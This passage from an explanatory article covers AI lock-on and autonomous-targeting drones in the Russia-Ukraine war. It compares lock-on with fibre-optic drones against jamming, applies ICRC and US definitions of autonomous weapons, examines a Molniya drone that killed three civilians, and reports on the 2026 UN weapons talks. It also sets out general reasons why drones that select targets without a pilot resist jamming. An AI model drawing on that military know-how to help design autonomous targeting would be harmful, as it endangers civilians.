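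Russia made a similar choice. ISW thinks Russian developers worked on fibre-optic drones alongside machine vision, probably so they would not have to wait for machine vision to mature.

The shift to fibre-optic drones has continued. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September that they now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Soldiers from Khartiia and Azov, which LB.ua describes as the Guard's two leading corps, have also praised their AI drones, so the Guard has not overlooked that technology.

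These purchases are good evidence of what armies trusted, because paying for the cable meant giving up other equipment. They are consistent with the view that many drones were failing before lock-on. But they do not prove that lock-on worked badly, because a cable also lets the crew watch the drone all the way to the target. Commanders could therefore see fibre-optic drones succeed, but jamming might have cut the video from a lock-on drone before it hit its target.

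Oleksiy Babenko, director of the Ukrainian FPV manufacturer Vyriy, argued that fibre-optic drones could complement lock-on drones but not replace them. In an interview quoted by Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko, he said fibre-optic drones could cover 10, 15 or even 20 kilometres, while guidance systems were for long-distance flights. The manufacturer who called lock-on "raw" partly agreed, saying it worked normally on fixed-wing attack drones, which fly far enough to drop below the radio horizon.

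Babenko's limit of 20 kilometres now looks too low. In September 2026 a Russian soldier who winds cable for drones told the military television channel Zvezda that 10 kilometres had been a serious achievement when he started, and that crews were now talking about 50. The channel belongs to one side in the war, and the length of a spool doesn't show how many drones reach the end of it. A longer cable weighs more and is more likely to snag. Still, his account suggests that cable is taking over some of the distances Babenko had reserved for lock-on.

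### Lock-on and jammers in 2026

Lock-on became much more common after 2024. The Kyiv Independent called it "fairly standard issue" on Ukrainian FPV drones, only months after ISW said that neither army used AI drones at scale. The two assessments probably differ partly because ISW was looking at a wider group of AI functions, including drones that find their own targets. According to 24 Kanal, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment and a former drone operator, said in August 2026 that a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones had lock-on, though he gave no percentage.

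Pilots also may not use lock-on every time they have it. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko suggested that manufacturers might build it into basic FPV drones as an option for particular situations. A pilot with a clear picture and a good link may prefer to fly the whole attack by hand. If the National Guard's figure is right, at most 30 percent of its drones depend on radio, so lock-on can help only those drones against jamming.

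Russian use is harder to measure. The Ukrainian technology publication AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a research group, reported in November 2026 that Russia was using drones and missiles that lock on automatically and continue after losing contact with their operator, but their study mainly concerns long-range weapons. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes object-recognition software that Ukrainian investigators found in wreckage, but software that chooses a target goes beyond ordinary lock-on.

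Some of the technical complaints from 2025 may be out of date. The Fourth Law's module, for instance, followed a moving car in the practice run that NPR watched. CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise a target grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. That is hard to reconcile with the manufacturer's statement that FPV cameras could not manage 500 metres, though some drones may have had better, more expensive cameras.

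Finding hidden targets has improved much less. In November 2026, Life.ru reported, the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that AI still could not replace an experienced FPV pilot in this task. A neural network may recognise a military vehicle, he said, but a person can use indirect signs to work out where one is hidden. Raikov had said much the same from the Ukrainian side more than a year earlier. Pilots also still did most of the flying, according to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into being in Ukraine"), a June article by Valle (2026) in the Norwegian engineering weekly Teknisk Ukeblad.

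Both armies still use jammers. RBC-Ukraine reported in July 2026 that soldiers were mounting compact jammers on armoured vehicles and at their positions. Its sources included TAF Industries, which profits from selling both drones and jammers. The article gives no purchase figures, so it doesn't show whether spending on jammers has risen or fallen. But TAF still has a manager for its jammer products, which suggests it still has customers for them.

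The most impressive figure for jamming comes from a Ukrainian unit that uses it. The 7th Air Assault Corps said in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppresses up to 95 percent of enemy drones with electronic warfare. It published the claim on 12 September 2025, the military holiday for EW specialists, in a message thanking its jammer crews. The corps listed its equipment, from anti-drone rifles and backpacks to vehicle-mounted and stationary systems, but did not say how it had counted the drones or over what period.

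"Up to 95 percent" may describe the corps' best day, and it cannot be a typical rate for all Russian drones if many of them were fibre-optic. The corps did not say how many of the drones had lock-on, or whether it counted a drone as suppressed when its pilot lost the picture. A drone that had already locked on might still have continued to its target. Like Azhnyuk's 80 percent, the figure comes from an interested party that did not explain its count.

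According to 112.ua, Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, called the Russian focus on jamming video links "100% correct" and said the front was packed with a Russian jamming system called Silok or Shchora. He was commenting on a Ukrainian drone unit that had found and destroyed one of these systems, whose long antennas are hard to hide. Drone crews would have less reason to hunt jammers if lock-on had already made jamming harmless.

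## Is a drone with lock-on an autonomous weapon?

Under the two definitions that matter most here, a drone whose pilot marks the target is not an autonomous weapon, although some kinds of lock-on come close. Some headlines call these drones "killer robots" because, if jamming cuts the link after lock-on, the drone may kill someone while no human is steering it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons in a 2021 position paper as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person launches the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the shape of a tank. The person does not choose the particular target and may not know exactly where or when the strike will happen.

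The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Under the directive, weapons are semi-autonomous if they are meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This category includes weapons that home in on a selected target, along with "fire and forget" missiles. The directive binds only the US military, but it covers homing more directly than the ICRC paper does.

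Both definitions depend on who selects the target, so the drone steering itself for the last few hundred metres does not make it an autonomous weapon. The American Javelin missile works similarly. A soldier locks it onto a tank, fires and takes cover while the missile homes in. An FPV pilot may know more about the target than the soldier with the Javelin does, because the drone's camera is closer to the target.

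### When the lock fails or the scene changes

Suppose a pilot marks a truck, the link drops, and the drone swerves toward a parked car that nobody selected. Under the US directive, the drone is still a semi-autonomous weapon, because that category covers weapons *intended* to attack only what an operator selected. A tracker that drifts onto the wrong pixels has malfunctioned. The Lancet-3 that veered from an armoured vehicle into debris probably failed in a similar way. The ICRC definition leads to much the same conclusion for a simple tracker, because such a tracker has no general target profile to match.

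The answer is less clear for a module that recognises types of object. If it loses the truck behind some trees and then looks for anything that resembles a truck, it may find a different one. It is then matching the scene against a target profile, and no person has chosen the second truck. The US directive forbids semi-autonomous weapons carried by unmanned craft from selecting new targets when communications fail. Two drones could therefore look identical to their pilots but belong in different categories, and the difference would appear only after the drones had lost both the link and the original target.

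Marking a target from far away causes a similar problem. The Ukrainian pilot "Mex" said he could set a mark 2 to 3 kilometres from a car, a distance that a drone flying at 20 metres per second would take 100 to 150 seconds to cover. If he is actually marking a spot on the road, and the software looks for a car when the drone gets there, the software chooses the target whenever there are two cars.

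Suppose the lock holds, but a woman walks out of a house beside the truck. A drone that locked on at 500 metres takes 25 seconds to arrive. During that time the pilot could steer it away over a working link, but not if the link is jammed. The drone is still not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because the pilot selected the truck. Being unable to call off the strike doesn't change that, since an artillery crew can't recall a shell either.

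The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, requires attackers to take feasible precautions and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A pilot who expects jamming has to do most of the checking this requires before lock-on. A longer lock-on range helps the drone get past a jammer, but it makes the checking harder and reduces the pilot's control over what the drone hits, because the pilot sees less detail at 500 metres than at 100, and more can change during a 25-second flight than a 5-second one.

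Beskrestnov distinguishes between recognising a target, selecting one with AI, and steering toward it automatically. He was discussing Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones, in comments reported in prm.ua's *Can UAVs automatically capture targets*, but the distinction helps with all of these cases. He said that modern cameras can already recognise objects, but that systems that select their own targets were still in the first stages of combat testing on both sides.

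The distinction also applies to FPV drones, though he was not talking about them. Software can outline every person in view and still leave the choice to the pilot.

### The Molniya without an antenna

On 1 July 2026 Ukrainian media reported a warning from Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, about a drone that seemed to need no operator after launch. It was a Molniya ("Lightning"), a small, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing attack drone. According to BlackSeaNews (2026), it had struck a site in Ukraine although it had no control antenna, only a camera and a computer. Beskrestnov called this "a bad sign" and said that drones would soon navigate, search for targets and strike fully autonomously.

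Beskrestnov had seen the same arrangement on the V2U, another Russian drone. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Beskrestnov believed that Russia was using it to train a neural network, and the results now seemed to be reaching the Molniya, a cheaper drone that Russia builds in large numbers. On 3 July, DSnews (2026) reported him as saying that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya on a mass scale in the city of Zaporizhzhia. He warned that drone detectors, which pick up radio signals, no longer helped.

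Three days later a Molniya killed three civilians there. The main account is a New York Times report by Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which relies on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks.

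The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identified the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

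Part of the investigators' evidence was that the drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator's signals. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images the drone navigated by and code that they said showed which types of object it would recognise and attack.

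The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was flying these drones by radio. The radio silence is weaker evidence, since Beskrestnov had warned earlier that some Molniyas use frequencies that most detectors miss. Neither clue shows that the drones select targets, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates also needs no antenna and could use the same computer to navigate by landmarks. The main evidence for target selection is therefore the code, which the public knows only from the Ukrainian officials' description.

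Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The module seems weaker proof than the code, because Nvidia sells it to students and startups for many purposes, and it could run ordinary lock-on software. Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But as Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia was probably testing drones that pick their own aim point, but it is less certain what this drone's software was doing in its last seconds, and it may not have picked a tank yet.

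"Guided entirely by AI" accurately describes how the drone was steered, but people seem to have chosen to attack petrol stations in a city. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, and also at military recruitment centres, though nobody knows why. The three victims died because the drone flew into a building, which a human pilot could also have done.

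This drone probably counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC definition, because it was to strike whatever matched its profile of a propane tank, and nobody had chosen which tank. Under the US directive it is arguably semi-autonomous, because an operator who sends a drone to the tanks at one station may have selected a "specific target group". Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it to Kramer as a "preprogrammed tool" trained in virtual reality to track particular objects, which fits the semi-autonomous reading fairly well. That reading would fit badly if the drone could also have dived at any other propane tank it passed on the way, and there is no published account of whether it could.

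The Molniya is a much better example of the strong version of the claim about electronic warfare than any drone with ordinary lock-on. It has no control or video link, so a jammer can't cut it off from a pilot before it reaches its target. Jamming satellite navigation would probably not stop it either, since it can follow landmarks.

But these advantages come from software that navigates and finds an aim point without a pilot, not from lock-on. The Molniya also had an easier task than most FPV drones, because a petrol station doesn't move and operators can load pictures of the route in advance. Hitting fuel tanks would be weak evidence that a drone could find a camouflaged truck without a pilot.

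Ukraine is testing drones of this kind too. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as defence minister, told The New York Times in July that Ukrainian forces were trying out AI systems that select targets in Crimea. Meduza says that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a June report that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 without human oversight. The journal treats the report as unconfirmed.

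### How lock-on gets confused with target selection

Russian media quickly used Beskrestnov's warning. Lenta.ru's headline, *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026), means "Russian Molniya attacked a target without a pilot", a fair summary of what he wrote. But the article ends by mentioning another Russian drone that can keep pursuing a target if it loses its link. That sounds like lock-on, and the article doesn't explain how it differs from what Beskrestnov described. BlackSeaNews likewise ended its report by mentioning a version of the long-range Geran drone that finishes an attack after losing contact with its operator.

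Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital ministry, went further. It introduced the same warning by saying that the defence industry was making drones "increasingly effective and independent" of enemy electronic warfare, which makes one antenna-less drone sound like evidence about drones in general. A Russian outlet could use the Ukrainian official's alarm as unusually convincing evidence that Russian weapons were strong. Life.ru also wrote that the Molniya had hit a Ukrainian military facility, whereas the other two reports mention only a site in Ukraine.

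In May 2026 the pro-war Russian channel Dva Mayora ("Two Majors") claimed that Ukraine was using drones with "combat artificial intelligence" that home in on the outlines of faces and on a stored heat signature. Litnarovych reported in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* that nobody had independently verified this. A Ukrainian channel that analyses public footage offered a simpler explanation for the video, saying that the drone flew up and fired a directional charge from about 10 metres away.

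The simpler explanation is more likely. A drone flying at someone's head looks the same on video whether a pilot is steering it, a pilot has locked it onto the person, or software has picked the person out. A face is also hard to detect because it is so small in the picture. If the camera has a 120-degree field of view and the picture is 720 pixels wide, a face 20 centimetres across is only about 4 to 7 pixels wide at 10 metres. A better camera or a thermal one could pick out a person from much further away, but without needing to recognise a face. Even if the drone did follow a face, the pilot might have chosen that face.

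### Who should make the choice?

Manufacturers usually answer that a human still selects the target. An engineer at The Fourth Law told NPR this about the company's drones, and said they also have safeguards. The company's founder, Azhnyuk, compared the drones to "calculators", no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. That is a good answer to the fear of a robot rebellion, but critics of autonomous weapons mostly worry that a machine will follow its instructions and hit the wrong person.

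Azhnyuk also told NPR that this kind of software can fly to a target, navigate or choose a target autonomously. A person chooses the target in the version the company demonstrated, but a later version could drop that step. In October the company's communications director, Maksym Savanevskyi, gave LB.ua an interview under the headline that it is "already impossible" to stop the development. His company sells the technology, so he has an interest in that being true, but the claim is hard to dismiss because both armies are testing such systems.

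Jamming gives supporters of a treaty an argument for acting soon. Each time a defender jams a longer part of the flight, the attacker has a reason to automate that part, and the step after lock-on is a drone that finds the target itself. Pilots are also prime targets, as Kramer notes, so an army can protect its own soldiers by replacing them with software. On this view, a commander who promises to keep a human in charge may break that promise within a month of heavy jamming, whereas a treaty that bound both sides would at least remove the fear that the enemy will go first. The weakness of this argument is that compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector could not easily tell from the outside whether a drone waits for its pilot to choose the target, and a software update could change whether it does.

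Opponents of new rules argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, whether a person or a computer does the aiming, and commanders remain responsible for what they launch. The Zaporizhzhia strike gives this view some support, because an attack aimed at a civilian petrol station would be illegal with any weapon. Some experts went further, telling Kramer that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a drone that can check its target before striking may be safer than a shell.

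Rights groups and the Red Cross reply that this leaves machines to interpret the law, and that nobody can fully predict what a trained system will do. Existing law also depends on knowing who made a decision. If a drone kills a civilian after losing its link to the pilot, investigators may struggle to tell whether the pilot marked that person or the software switched to them.

### The UN talks in 2026

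Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 5 September 2026, after more than ten years of talks, they agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Agence France-Presse called it a first step toward talks on a possible treaty (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Geo News, 2026).

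The text is not binding. According to ZN.ua's *У Женеві 128 держав погодили міжнародні правила для автономної зброї*, which retells a Reuters report, the United States and Russia opposed stricter international rules and preferred national ones. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, said the last hours of negotiation had badly diluted the text, including the definition and the measures to protect civilians. The definition matters for lock-on. A definition based on target selection would exclude most FPV drones, while one that also counted steering without a human would include many of them, along with many guided missiles.

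Later that month, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned the UN General Assembly that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR. He had reasons to make the danger sound close, because he wants foreign support against Russia and his own forces were testing drones that choose targets. He was also better placed than most leaders to know how far those tests had gone.

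The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), based on Reuters reporting. The conference had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

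The states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told Agence France-Presse that some states had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He expected the work to determine which weapons states can ban and which they can only regulate. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

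Thöni called it a significant achievement, while Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. One diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it "could have been much worse". Any member of the CCW can block a decision, so some observers and former military officers now say states should be ready to negotiate outside it, according to Chronicle.lu. That could produce stricter rules sooner, but Russia would not have to join.
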